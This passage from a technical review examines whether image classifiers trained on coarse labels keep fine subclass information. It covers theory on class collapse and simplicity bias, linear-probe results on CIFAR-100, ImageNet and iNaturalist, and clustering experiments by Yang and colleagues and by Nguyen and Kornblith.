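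Xue and colleagues prove that some of these solutions let a linear probe recover the subclass almost perfectly on new inputs. In a simplified case, there are 5,000 training inputs, each with noise of size 1 on its own axis, and fluffiness is +1 or −1. An output can have a weight of 1 on the fluffiness axis, −1 on the noise axis of each fluffy training animal, and +1 on the noise axis of each sleek one. The noise then cancels the fluffiness on every training input, so the output is zero and adding these weights to any solution leaves the training loss unchanged. A new animal almost always has its noise on some other axis, so the output gives its fluffiness.

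This construction only works if there are many more axes than inputs. The theorem requires d to be much larger than the square of the number of training inputs, which makes it unlikely that two of them share a noise axis. The construction also needs large weights. The squared weights of this one output sum to 5,001, while ignoring fluffiness would add nothing to the total. Xue and colleagues prove that if fluffiness averages zero, the solution with the smallest total squared weights, the minimum-norm solution, puts no weight on the subclass axis, so no linear probe can beat guessing. If the average is not zero, the remaining weight is of order σ divided by the square root of the number of training inputs, and vanishes as the training set grows.

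The construction shows that collapse on the training set doesn't logically imply collapse on new inputs. But it is a poor model of how networks would keep subclass features in practice, because it depends on thousands of exact cancellations, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce them.

Gradient descent can also learn the subclass early in training, for a different reason. While the weights are tiny, the second term of the loss has little effect, and the weights grow exponentially along the directions in which the class averages are largest. Suppose the class axis has the values φ and −φ, and fluffiness has an average of μ over all animals, as fur length would, since every animal has some fur. The growth rate is proportional to φ² along the class axis and to 1 + μ² along a direction that combines fluffiness with the constant term b. If 1 + μ² is larger than φ², the weights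 grow fastest along the combined direction. Xue and colleagues prove that a linear probe can then read the subclass almost perfectly on new inputs, after a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with √d and with the inverse of the starting weights.

The network learns about fluffiness because the average fluffiness is not zero, and it becomes able to separate fluffy dogs from sleek ones as a by-product. If the average were zero, the class averages would contain no information about fluffiness and the theorem would not apply.

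Xue and colleagues observe the later loss of the subclass only in experiments. They ran a simulation with 1,000 images, five versions of each and 2,000 dimensions. After 45 passes through the training data, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated on test inputs, but the subclasses then merged. An image network showed the same rise and fall in subclass accuracy. The simulation has far fewer dimensions than the theorems require. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on having that many, but it also means that the theorems don't directly explain it.

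### Simplicity bias

Xue and colleagues conjecture that the later loss of the subclass is caused by simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to settle on simple solutions when many fit the training data. If the class axis is enough to minimise the training loss, a network that also tracks fluffiness is more complicated than necessary, and continued training may remove the excess. They prove that the simplest solution, in the sense of smallest weights, lacks the subclass, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches it. Minimising the contrastive loss amounts to factorising a matrix, and researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent on such problems favours small weights or low rank, meaning few independent directions.

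Li and colleagues likewise call averaging a form of simplicity bias, meaning that the boundary between the classes is nearly linear and built from one combination of the clusters. Hong and colleagues use a different kind of simplicity when they describe a network that learns only the most frequent features as taking a shortcut. Another common version of the idea, that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, does not fit Xue and colleagues' network, which learns the subclass early and then drops it. Simplicity bias therefore explains a result only if one specifies the measure of simplicity and shows that training favours it.

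For ordinary classifiers, small weights are the measure with the best theoretical support. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, build on an existing theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Suppose that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the log loss of such a network low enough. The weights then keep growing, but their direction converges to a KKT point of this problem:

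minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

Here θ stands for all the weights. A KKT point meets the standard first-order conditions for a minimum, but a solution with smaller weights may exist. Li and colleagues point out that convergence can also be extremely slow, with an error that shrinks no faster than 1/log t after t steps. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect gradient descent to favour small weights even without weight decay, which penalizes large weights directly.

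Small weights remove a subclass feature only if the network can classify the data without it. In Xue and colleagues' data, a single axis separates all dogs from all cats, so the network doesn't need fluffiness. Li and colleagues' data has no such axis because each breed has its own. The network must still respond to every breed, and it keeps its weights small by responding to all of them equally.

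### Which assumptions hold for deep networks

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shared by the whole class | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation | Cubic near zero | ReLU | ReLU | None (linear) |
| Loss | Unhinged | Log loss | Log loss | Supervised contrastive |
| Training covered | One early stopping time | About 1/η to exp(√k) steps | T* steps to any polynomial number | Early steps, and the minimum-norm solution |
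| Subclasses | Apart on training inputs | Nearly equal responses | About k times weaker than the common feature | Learned early, absent at minimum norm |

Most image classifiers use ReLU or a similar activation, minimise log loss and train until they fit the data. In these respects they are more like the networks of Li and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues than the cubic network, whose training is stopped early. But we can't infer from their activation and loss function that they lose subclass features, because the ResNets in which Yang and colleagues found clear subclass structure also use ReLU.

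Li and colleagues assume smaller learning rates and starting weights than are used in practice. Their learning rate is at most of order 1/d², where d is the number of input values, and the variance of their starting weights is smaller still. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, 1/d² is about 0.0000001, while Yang and colleagues trained their image networks with initial learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. The assumption is stricter than necessary, since averaging appeared in Li and colleagues' simulations at a rate of 0.001, but the averaging weakened with larger rates and starting weights. In the neural tangent kernel limit, a theoretical extreme for very wide networks, Hong and colleagues note that the features barely change during training, so any subclasses that the random starting features separate would stay separate. Real networks lie somewhere between this limit and the tiny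 starting weights of the averaging theorem.

The choice of labels determines how rare the subclass features are and whether the subclasses share features. A natural class such as "dog" has many breeds with plenty of shared features, and Hong and colleagues predict weak breed features in this situation. A class that merges airplanes with dogs has only two subclasses, which share hardly any features that other classes lack. The network therefore has to detect airplanes and dogs separately at some stage, whatever the last layer does with the result. Subclasses should thus survive better in arbitrary classes than in natural ones, and Yang and colleagues' image experiments show this pattern.

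The assumption of minimum norm holds only approximately. Weight decay favors smaller norms, but training balances it against the loss and stops after a finite time. The theorem about KKT points requires a homogeneous network, and bias terms in several layers break that condition. The theorem also concerns log loss, so it does not directly support Xue and colleagues' conjecture about the contrastive loss.

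Deep networks have more than one trained layer, their features aren't at exact right angles, and their heads usually aren't frozen. Poodles and beagles share most of their features, and Li and colleagues' simulations relaxed the right angles only slightly, to a cosine of 0.009 between centres. Depth may matter even more, because in the models in these proofs, the layer that detects the breeds is also the layer a probe would examine. In a deep network, the last layer could average the breeds together while earlier layers still separate them, as happened when Li and colleagues put two new layers on top of a trained ResNet.

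## Reading fine labels from coarse-trained features with linear probes

The proofs leave open what a deep network keeps, but researchers can measure it by training a network on coarse labels and then fitting a linear probe for the fine ones. They often fit the probe on the same images used for the coarse training, which may bias the result against the subclasses. Hui and colleagues found that features vary less within a class on training images than on new ones. The probe may therefore learn from breeds that lie closer together than they do in the test. Fitting it on a separate set of images would avoid this.

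### What to compare a probe with

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing what accuracy the coarse classes alone would allow. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 coarse groups of five, such as large carnivores. If the features held only the group, a probe could still get 20% right by naming one class per group, as in Hui and colleagues' example of weak collapse. With C coarse classes, F fine classes and equally many test images of each fine class, this limit is C/F. A probe could not exceed it if the features of new images had collapsed completely, so an accuracy well above C/F shows that some difference between subclasses survived.

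An untrained network is a useful baseline because random layers transform an image without removing all the information in it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew large letters made of small copies of another letter and passed them through AlexNet, an early image network, with random weights. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. If coarse training starts from weights already trained on another task, researchers should also probe the network before the coarse training.

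Shuffling the fine labels before fitting the probe can reveal leaks in the procedure, since accuracy on new images should then fall to chance. Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues ran a related check for memorisation in an appendix to *Grafit* (2020), which presents a method for learning fine distinctions from coarse labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 coarse groups of CIFAR-100, split each group's training images into two random halves, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the halves apart. It got 53.7% of those same training images right, compared with the 50% expected from knowing only the coarse group. A linear probe on such features therefore has little room to memorise arbitrary labels, and its success on real subclasses must come mostly from structure in the features.

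A network of the same design trained on the fine labels gives a rough estimate of the highest accuracy possible on these images. It isn't a strict upper limit, because networks trained on coarser labels occasionally do slightly better.

### Coarse-trained networks against fine-trained ones

Huh, Agrawal and Efros ran an early version of this test in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016). They grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, and trained AlexNet from scratch on the groups. They then used nearest neighbours rather than a linear probe, giving each image the fine class of the images with the most similar features. On fine classes that had not been training labels, accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes.

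Only 62 of the 127 labels combined multiple ImageNet classes. They covered 935 classes, about 15 per label, and the other 65 labels were original ImageNet classes. Huh and colleagues also trained networks on between 9 and 918 classes and then retrained only the last layer on all 1,000, which amounts to a linear probe. As the number of training classes increased, accuracy on ImageNet rose much faster than accuracy on other visual tasks.

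Touvron and colleagues later used the same 127 groups with ResNet-50, a larger and more modern network. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, used only 11 groups, one of which contained 118 kinds of dog. Both teams were developing better methods, and their coarse-trained networks served as baselines:

| Data and coarse labels | Test | Coarse-only limit | Coarse-trained | Fine-trained |
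|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 labels (Touvron and colleagues) | Nearest neighbours | 20% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 labels (Xu and colleagues) | Nearest neighbour | 20% | 37.1% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet, 127 labels (Touvron and colleagues) | Nearest neighbours | 12.7% | 54.7% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, 11 labels (Xu and colleagues) | Nearest neighbour | 1.1% | 21.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 11 labels (Xu and colleagues) | Linear probe | 1.1% | 60.4% | 76.2% |

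Every coarse-trained network beat the coarse-only limit, most by a wide margin, so none of them underwent complete class collapse.

The last two rows describe the same networks. With 11 training labels, the nearest neighbour was right less than a third as often as with fine training, but a linear probe came within 16 percentage points of fine training. A linear probe can use small differences that hardly affect distances, as in the worked example of a collapsed network. Clustering can disagree with a probe for the same reason. The probe result supports the conclusion that much of the fine-grained information is there but contributes little to the distances. This is milder than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that networks trained on coarse labels often neglect fine-grained patterns.

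Even so, training on coarse labels was not an especially good way to get fine-grained features. In the same comparison, a network trained without labels to recognise different views of the same image reached 67.5% with a linear probe. The fine-trained network in the last two rows came from a public software library, so its training differed in more than the labels.

How much fine detail ends up in the features depends on the training procedure as well as the coarse labels. Touvron and colleagues cite 54.2% accuracy for an earlier network trained on the same 20 coarse CIFAR-100 labels, and they attribute their own 71.8% to a stronger training procedure.

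*Grafit* also reports much higher figures with a linear classifier. The coarse-trained network reached 82.3% on CIFAR-100 and 78.1% on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% and 79.3% after fine training. If the features were frozen, those learned from 127 coarse labels separated the fine classes almost as well as those learned from fine labels. But *Grafit* describes fine-tuning a linear classifier on top of the features and doesn't make clear whether the layers below stayed fixed. If they also changed, the figures would partly measure how well the network learned the fine classes afterwards. The 60.4% from Xu and colleagues is safer evidence because they state that the features were fixed.

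### Whether coarse training adds the distinction or only leaves it there

A probe can succeed because coarse training taught the network features that happen to separate the subclasses, or because the network already separated them before coarse training and the training didn't destroy that separation. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the result with that of a probe on the starting network.

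In their main experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one shape with one texture and one colour, with the three attributes varying independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one attribute, then probed for all three. The trained attribute became easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other two became harder to read than in an untrained network, but stayed above the chance level of 14.3%. Comparing the results only with chance would have suggested that a network trained on shape had learned about colour, when training had made colour harder to read.

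This could happen even to an attribute that was useful for the task. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet favoured colour, which was easier to read from the untrained network, and in two of its upper layers shape became less readable than before training. Similarly, if one feature is enough to identify dogs, other features that also identify dogs and might help separate the breeds may become less readable.

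Hermann and Lampinen also tested features that are hard to compute. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy property, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which required combining digits nonlinearly. The easy property remained fairly readable from the last hidden layer even when it did not help with the task. The hard one was reliably readable only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Single input digits from either half could be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when the property they carried was useless for the task. Much of the information needed to compute the hard property had therefore survived, but the network had not combined it. Similarly, a network's features might still contain the information needed to detect a subtle difference between two breeds, even if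 no layer combines it.

These attributes can vary independently of the class, since a triangle can have any colour, but a subclass always belongs to the same class, as poodles do to dogs. Features that help a network recognise dogs may also vary between breeds, so coarse training could make breeds easier to read as a side effect.

The results on iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of photographs of living things, suggest that this does happen. Touvron and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 at each level of the biological taxonomy, with ordinary log loss, and tested how well nearest neighbours identified the 8,142 species:

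| Label used in training | Number of labels | Coarse-only limit | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 1 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Kingdom | 6 | 0.07% | 6.3% |
| Phylum | 25 | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Class | 57 | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| Order | 272 | 3.3% | 31.2% |
| Family | 1,118 | 13.7% | 51.3% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Species | 8,142 | 100% | 60.2% |

The untrained network could barely be used to identify species, so the random starting weights can account for hardly any of the 51.3% accuracy after family training. Training on even six labels, for groups as broad as animals and plants, raised species accuracy about twentyfold. Species accuracy was highest after genus training, but it needs to be compared with the coarse-only limit, because perfect knowledge of the genus alone would already allow 54.1%.

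These results probably differ from Hermann and Lampinen's because the images are harder. Random layers already revealed the colours and shapes in their simple pictures, so training could remove a lot of this information but add little. Random layers reveal almost nothing about the species of a bird in a photograph. To recognise the bird's family, a network has to learn to detect beaks, feathers and markings, which also differ between species. If this explanation is right, coarse training helps most when the coarse and fine tasks need similar features and those features are hard to compute. It should help less when the coarse task is easy. The low accuracy after training on kingdoms fits this, although there were also far fewer labels.

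### The effect of feature width

Hermann and Lampinen narrowed two of AlexNet's upper layers to 29 units in the task with shapes and colours, and left the effect of width an open question. Sevetlidis tests this effect in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, first on the artificial data mentioned earlier, in which each of two classes has five levels of certainty.

The levels play the part of subclasses, and all ten combinations of class and level are equally common. The input is a list of numbers that shows the class strongly and the level weakly, mixed with irrelevant variation and noise. In coarse training, the network learns to predict only the class. In a second kind of training, it learns the exact probability of a positive label, which differs for all ten combinations, so the loss rewards the network for keeping them apart. Sevetlidis trained a narrow and a wide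 network for each task, froze them, and fitted probes. The averages over 30 runs were:

| Network | Class | Level | Class and level together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Random weights, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Trained on class, narrow | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Trained on class, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Trained on probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
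| Trained on probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |

The narrow network trained on the class comes very close to class collapse. A probe on its features picked the right one of the ten combinations 21.2% of the time, and a probe given only the class would do so 20% of the time. The wide network, trained on the same labels, kept part of the difference between levels. Width therefore mattered even though the loss did not reward either network for representing the level.

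However, the wide network did not learn the levels from its coarse labels, since training neither added nor removed much information about the subclasses. Random weights gave a higher accuracy for the level alone (34.7%, compared with 31.3% after training). The trained network did better on class and level together, but only because it always got the class right. When the class was right, the level was also right about 37% of the time for both networks (joint accuracy divided by class accuracy).

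Training on probabilities made the combinations considerably more readable at both widths, as the analysis of log loss would suggest. Its effect on the level alone looks smaller because the probability of a positive label rises with the level in one class and falls in the other. The fifth level, for example, means a 95% chance in one class and a 5% chance in the other, so the probability identifies the level only if the class is also known.

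### Species features after training on families

Sevetlidis's second experiment uses photographs from iNaturalist, a balanced set of 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families. There are 30 training images and 10 test images per species. All the trained networks start from a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet. Sevetlidis trained them further on families, genera or species, with either 512 features or a bottleneck of 64, and then fitted linear probes to the frozen features. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

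| Features | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 20.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Pretrained, before further training | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Trained on families, 512 features | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on families, 64 features | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on genera, 512 features | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on species, 512 features | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
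| Trained on species, 64 features | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |

The coarse-only limit for species is 40/277, or 14.4%, and probes on both family-trained networks scored well above it. With shuffled species labels, accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the result. The probes could also distinguish species within a family. When their choices were limited to species in the true family, accuracy was 49.8% with 512 features and 36.6% with 64, compared with 62.5% after species training and 14.4% for guessing.

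Training on family labels lowered species accuracy from the pretrained network's 46.2% to 42.9%, compared with 4.9% for the random encoder, and left genus accuracy almost unchanged. The pretrained network had already learned from ImageNet's 1,000 fairly fine classes, which include dozens of kinds of bird and over a hundred kinds of dog. The experiment therefore measures how much fine detail a network retains after retraining on coarse labels, and it can't show that those labels taught the network anything about species. Sevetlidis likewise describes the species information as retained. Testing whether coarse labels teach a network about species would require starting from random weights, as *Grafit* appears to do for its networks at each taxonomic level.

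Retention still matters because people often adapt a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. Here, most of the species information survived, at least with 512 features. How much survives presumably also depends on how long the new training lasts and how strongly it changes the weights. A network whose weights barely changed would keep nearly all the information, whatever the labels were.

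The bottleneck removed much more species information. Species accuracy after family training was 11 points lower with 64 features than with 512, and nearly 15 points lower than before the training. Size alone can't explain this, since a 64-feature network trained on species labels reached 51.5%. The narrow layer could hold species information, but predicting the family labels didn't require it. The narrow network also had the highest family accuracy in the table, so losing species information didn't hurt its performance on the task it was trained for.

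But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of width. The 64-feature layer was probably new and had to learn from the family labels what to pass on, while the 512 features, the usual number for a ResNet-18, may have come straight from the pretrained network. Randomly projecting the pretrained features down to 64 numbers would show how much species information the narrowing alone removes. The networks trained on artificial data don't have this problem because they weren't pretrained, and width made a clear difference in them too.

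### Why agreement with brain responses is not a subclass probe

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) report results that might seem to be much stronger evidence for coarse training. They trained hundreds of networks from scratch on ImageNet images with between 2 and 64 broad labels, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes. With as few as eight labels, the networks matched or exceeded the 1,000-class networks in their agreement with activity in the higher visual areas of humans and macaques. The coarsely trained networks also agreed better with human judgments of which objects look alike, and the pattern held for several architectures.

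Mehta and Bonner measured agreement by computing how different a network's features were for each pair of images, doing the same for the brain responses, and correlating the two lists of differences. This method, representational similarity analysis, uses no fine labels and does not test whether two subclasses can be told apart. It also gives subclasses little weight. With 100 images, ten from each of ten broad categories, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are within a category. A network could erase every difference within the categories and still match the brain responses on most of the other pairs.

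Hermann and Lampinen found a similar effect when they compared networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard property learned both, yet its features were very similar to those of a network trained on the easy one alone. Two networks can therefore have a high similarity score even when a probe could read very different information from them. Mehta and Bonner attribute the better match with human judgments to clearer separation between broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. They also say that recognising finer categories clearly requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions. They found a similar trend when they fitted linear models from the features to brain activity, but these models predicted brain responses, not fine labels.

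The labels also contained information from other networks. For their main experiments, Mehta and Bonner computed features for every image with a pretrained network such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. They found the directions along which these features varied most and split the images at the median of each. Three splits gave eight labels. Each label thus carried at most three bits of information, but the boundaries between labels came from a network with much richer training. Because the splits applied to individual images, two photographs of poodles could receive different labels, so the labels are not strictly superclasses.

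A version with hand-made labels avoids this second problem. Mehta and Bonner sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into eight groups according to whether the object is natural or artificial, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors, so all images of a class got the same label. Networks trained on these groups agreed with the human brain as well as networks trained on all 1,000 classes did, and agreed with human judgments better. They did slightly worse than networks trained on the CLIP labels. The main result therefore doesn't depend on labels from a pretrained network. Because the hand-made groups are true superclasses, they would also suit a subclass test, in which a linear probe for the original 1,000 classes could show how much fine detail remains in the features.

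## Recovering subclasses by clustering, without fine labels

A linear probe for breed is trained on pictures labelled "poodle" or "beagle", so it can learn to separate the breeds even when the difference between them is faint. A clustering method has no breed labels and groups pictures by their distance in feature space, so it finds the breeds only if breed accounts for a good part of the distance between pictures of dogs.

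Clustering can find a real grouping other than the one a researcher has in mind, because nothing in the method favours that one. For example, it might sort dog pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes rather than by breed. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) introduces Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images in which the shape, texture, colour and number of the objects vary independently. The same images can therefore be sorted correctly in four unrelated ways, and even very strong models trained without labels fail on this simple benchmark. Photographs can be grouped in many more ways. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) notes that it is often unclear which criterion best describes a collection, or whether several valid ones coexist.

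Researchers commonly use two scores to compare clusters with the true subclasses. For purity, they name each cluster after its most common subclass and count the pictures that fit. Purity rises with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% if every picture has a cluster to itself. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (average of H(clusters) and H(subclasses) − E[I])

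Here I is the mutual information between clusters and subclasses, and E[I] is its average for random clusters of the same sizes. With two equally common breeds and many pictures, E[I] is close to zero. Two equal clusters that are each 90% one breed then have an AMI of 0.53. If the method instead splits each breed into two equal clusters, the four clusters have a purity of 100% but an AMI of 0.67.

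Clusters usually capture less information than a probe can read from the same features. *InfoTaxa* (2026) found this for taxonomic information in the features of BioCLIP 2, a pretrained network, on BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images. The gap grew towards the species level. In one case the clusters kept 91% of the readable information but had an AMI of only 0.53, probably because they split the true groups too finely. BioCLIP 2 was not trained on coarse labels, so this comparison is about clustering in general.

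### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues provide the best-known case in which clustering recovers the subclasses. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into pairs by index number, putting airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. Four of the five pairs combine an animal with a vehicle. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels for about 350 epochs, checked that neural collapse had occurred, and then looked for the original classes in the last-layer features.

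For every pair of original classes, they averaged the squared distance between the features of their images and plotted the results as a ten-by-ten heatmap, with darker squares for smaller distances. If the labels alone determined the features, an airplane would be as close to a dog, which shares its coarse label, as to another airplane. The heatmap would then show three equally dark diagonal lines, a central one for each class with itself and one on either side for the merged pairs. If only the images mattered, only the central line would appear.

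All three lines appeared, but the central one came first. Images from the same original class moved closer together early in training, and images from merged classes did so later. By the end, when no training errors remained, the central line was still clearly darker, so two airplanes were closer to each other than an airplane was to a dog.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether someone without the original labels could recover them:

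1. They reduced the features of the training images to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing data so that near neighbours stay close together.
2. Within each of the five superclasses, they ran k-means on the two-dimensional points to find two clusters, which gave ten new labels in all.
3. They went back to the full features and trained a linear classifier to predict these new labels.
4. They tested the classifier on new images, using the original ten classes as the correct answers.

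The classifier got more than 93% of the test images right, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. If the network's features had held only the superclass, the classifier could have reached only 50%. Failing to separate one pair would have lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the features must have separated even birds and horses, the only pair in which both classes are animals.

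The procedure did use some outside information. Nothing in the clusters shows which one contains the airplanes, so Yang and colleagues tried every matching of clusters to classes and reported the best. This helped very little, because two clusters can match two classes in only two ways, and meaningless clusters would score barely above 50% with the better matching. In practice, a few labelled pictures would settle the matching.

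Knowing the number of subclasses is a bigger advantage. Yang and colleagues set k-means to find exactly two groups in every superclass, which was the true number. If they had set it to three, it would have had to split a true class. People who suspect hidden subclasses in their own data rarely know how many there are. The two classes in each superclass were also equally common, which suits k-means because it tends to produce groups of similar size.

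t-SNE adapts to how densely the points lie, so it can make a tiny gap between two groups look wide. The result therefore shows that an image's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own original class, but not that the gap between the original classes is large compared with the distance between superclasses. After neural collapse, that gap should be small by comparison.

### How robust the result is

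Longer training did not remove the structure. When Yang and colleagues trained the same network for 1,000 passes, airplanes and dogs still formed separate groups in their plot of the first superclass. They conclude that the labels don't destroy the effect of the images, at least within a normal training budget. They repeated the standard experiment with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some produced much clearer subclasses than others. A different random pairing of the classes and a different architecture, DenseNet-121, gave similar results.

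Earlier work on GEORGE, a clustering method for finding subclasses on which a classifier does badly, attributed such clusters to differences in accuracy between the subclasses. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the clusters also appear when the network is equally accurate on both subclasses.

The reverse experiment supports the idea that the images themselves shape the features. Yang and colleagues split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the features moved towards ten clusters instead of 20. By the end, the network had separated the random halves, but the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

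The exception was VGG, an older design. When Yang and colleagues trained a VGG network on the five merged labels, the three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and were nearly equally dark, so the original classes were not distinct even early in training. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

However, for VGG they report only distances, and a heatmap of distances can hide subclasses that a probe would find. In the earlier example of a nearly collapsed dog-and-cat network, the average squared distance is 0.000016 between two dogs of the same breed, 0.000416 between dogs of different breeds, and about 4 between a dog and a cat. The first two would look identical on a map shaded evenly from 0 to 4, although a linear probe separates the breeds almost perfectly. The VGG result shows that the subclasses made little difference to the distances, but it is unknown whether a probe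 could have distinguished them.

### Natural classes and arbitrary ones

To test more realistic groups than airplanes with dogs, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five related classes. The subclasses separated much less clearly. In one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, although both stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, while the other three classes were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the subclasses separated much better.

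They show this contrast in t-SNE plots and give no score for the official superclasses. As described earlier, Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same 20 labels, and nearest neighbours identified the fine class of 71.8% of new images. The contrast therefore shouldn't be taken as a sign that the network lost most of the fine distinctions.

A simulation by Yang and colleagues isolates the effect of similarity between subclasses. They generated eight Gaussian clusters of 500 points, merged them in pairs and trained a small network on the merged labels. In half of the pairs, they placed both cluster centres near a common point, at a distance they could vary. To measure separation, they divided the average squared distance between points from different subclasses of a pair by the average for points from the same subclass. A ratio near 1 means no separation. The ratio rose clearly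 above 1 only when the subclasses were different enough to begin with.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, studied the same contrast with larger images and more architectures. They took their superclasses from *BREEDS*, a benchmark by Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2021) that rearranges part of ImageNet into a hierarchy based on appearance. The older WordNet hierarchy, by contrast, puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Nguyen and Kornblith used three sets, entity-13, living-17 and nonliving-26, each named after its number of superclasses. Every superclass has four subclasses, so "dog" in living-17, for example, contains four ImageNet dog classes.

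They trained each network on the superclass labels alone, for 400 passes through the training data, and then clustered the features of held-out images within each superclass using Ward's method. This method starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. Unlike k-means, it always gives the same clusters for the same features. They varied the number of clusters from four to 40 per superclass, in case the features followed distinctions finer than the ImageNet classes.

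On the natural superclasses, the clusters matched the subclasses poorly. In a preliminary test on the last hidden layer of a VGG-16, Ward's method reached a purity of 36.4% to 37.7% on the three sets, and k-means gave similar results. This is only slightly better than chance, since four random clusters of equal size would have a purity of about 31% with 50 held-out images per subclass, as in ImageNet's validation set. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length, as Nguyen and Kornblith did in their main experiments, improved the scores, but AMI remained low in every layer of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

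Nguyen and Kornblith then shuffled entity-13 by randomly reassigning its 52 subclasses to the 13 superclasses, still four to each, and trained new networks. AMI rose substantially throughout both architectures, most in the layers near the end. Shuffling living-17 had the same effect. But the coarse task also became harder, and accuracy on the superclasses fell from 92.2% to 88.3% for ResNet-50 and from 86.3% to 76.5% for VGG-16.

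The VGG-16 result also makes it unlikely that VGG networks are generally unable to separate subclasses. In Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments, the subclasses were clearest in the first of VGG-16's three fully connected layers, but at the end of ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues looked only at the last layer before the head, which may partly explain why they found no subclasses in VGG, though the two experiments also used different images and training.

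### Why related subclasses stay mixed

Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can solve a coarse task either by learning features that all the subclasses share or by learning separate features for each subclass and combining them at the end. Shared features are enough for a natural class such as "dog". A class that merges airplanes with dogs has hardly any shared features, so learning separate features may be simplest. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' theorem about common and rare features.

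Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated in 2025 or 2026, but recent work on related questions supports the explanation. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) grouped cats, dogs, cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 in different ways. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws or wheels, without learning how cats differ from dogs. To separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it has to distinguish cats from dogs and trucks from cars. That requires some features specific to cats and others specific to trucks, so the network should represent the two differently even though they share a label.

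Pirovano and colleagues call the first kind of task high in boundary redundancy, because most of the boundaries between fine classes are irrelevant to it. They trained small networks on either the fine or the coarse labels and tested both on the coarse task. Fine labels helped consistently when redundancy was low and never helped when it was high. They measured accuracy and did not look for subclasses in the coarse-trained features, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. They also found no general way to measure boundary redundancy. One rough substitute is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the coarse task. The higher this accuracy was, the less the fine labels helped.

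This would also explain why a network needs some depth before it separates subclasses. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) uses a toy problem in which one of two classes consists of two clusters. Linear models did not distinguish the clusters, while networks with three layers tended to draw their decision boundaries around them. *Intraclass clustering* (2021), a large experimental study, found that networks that separate clusters within a class more strongly tend to generalise better to new images.

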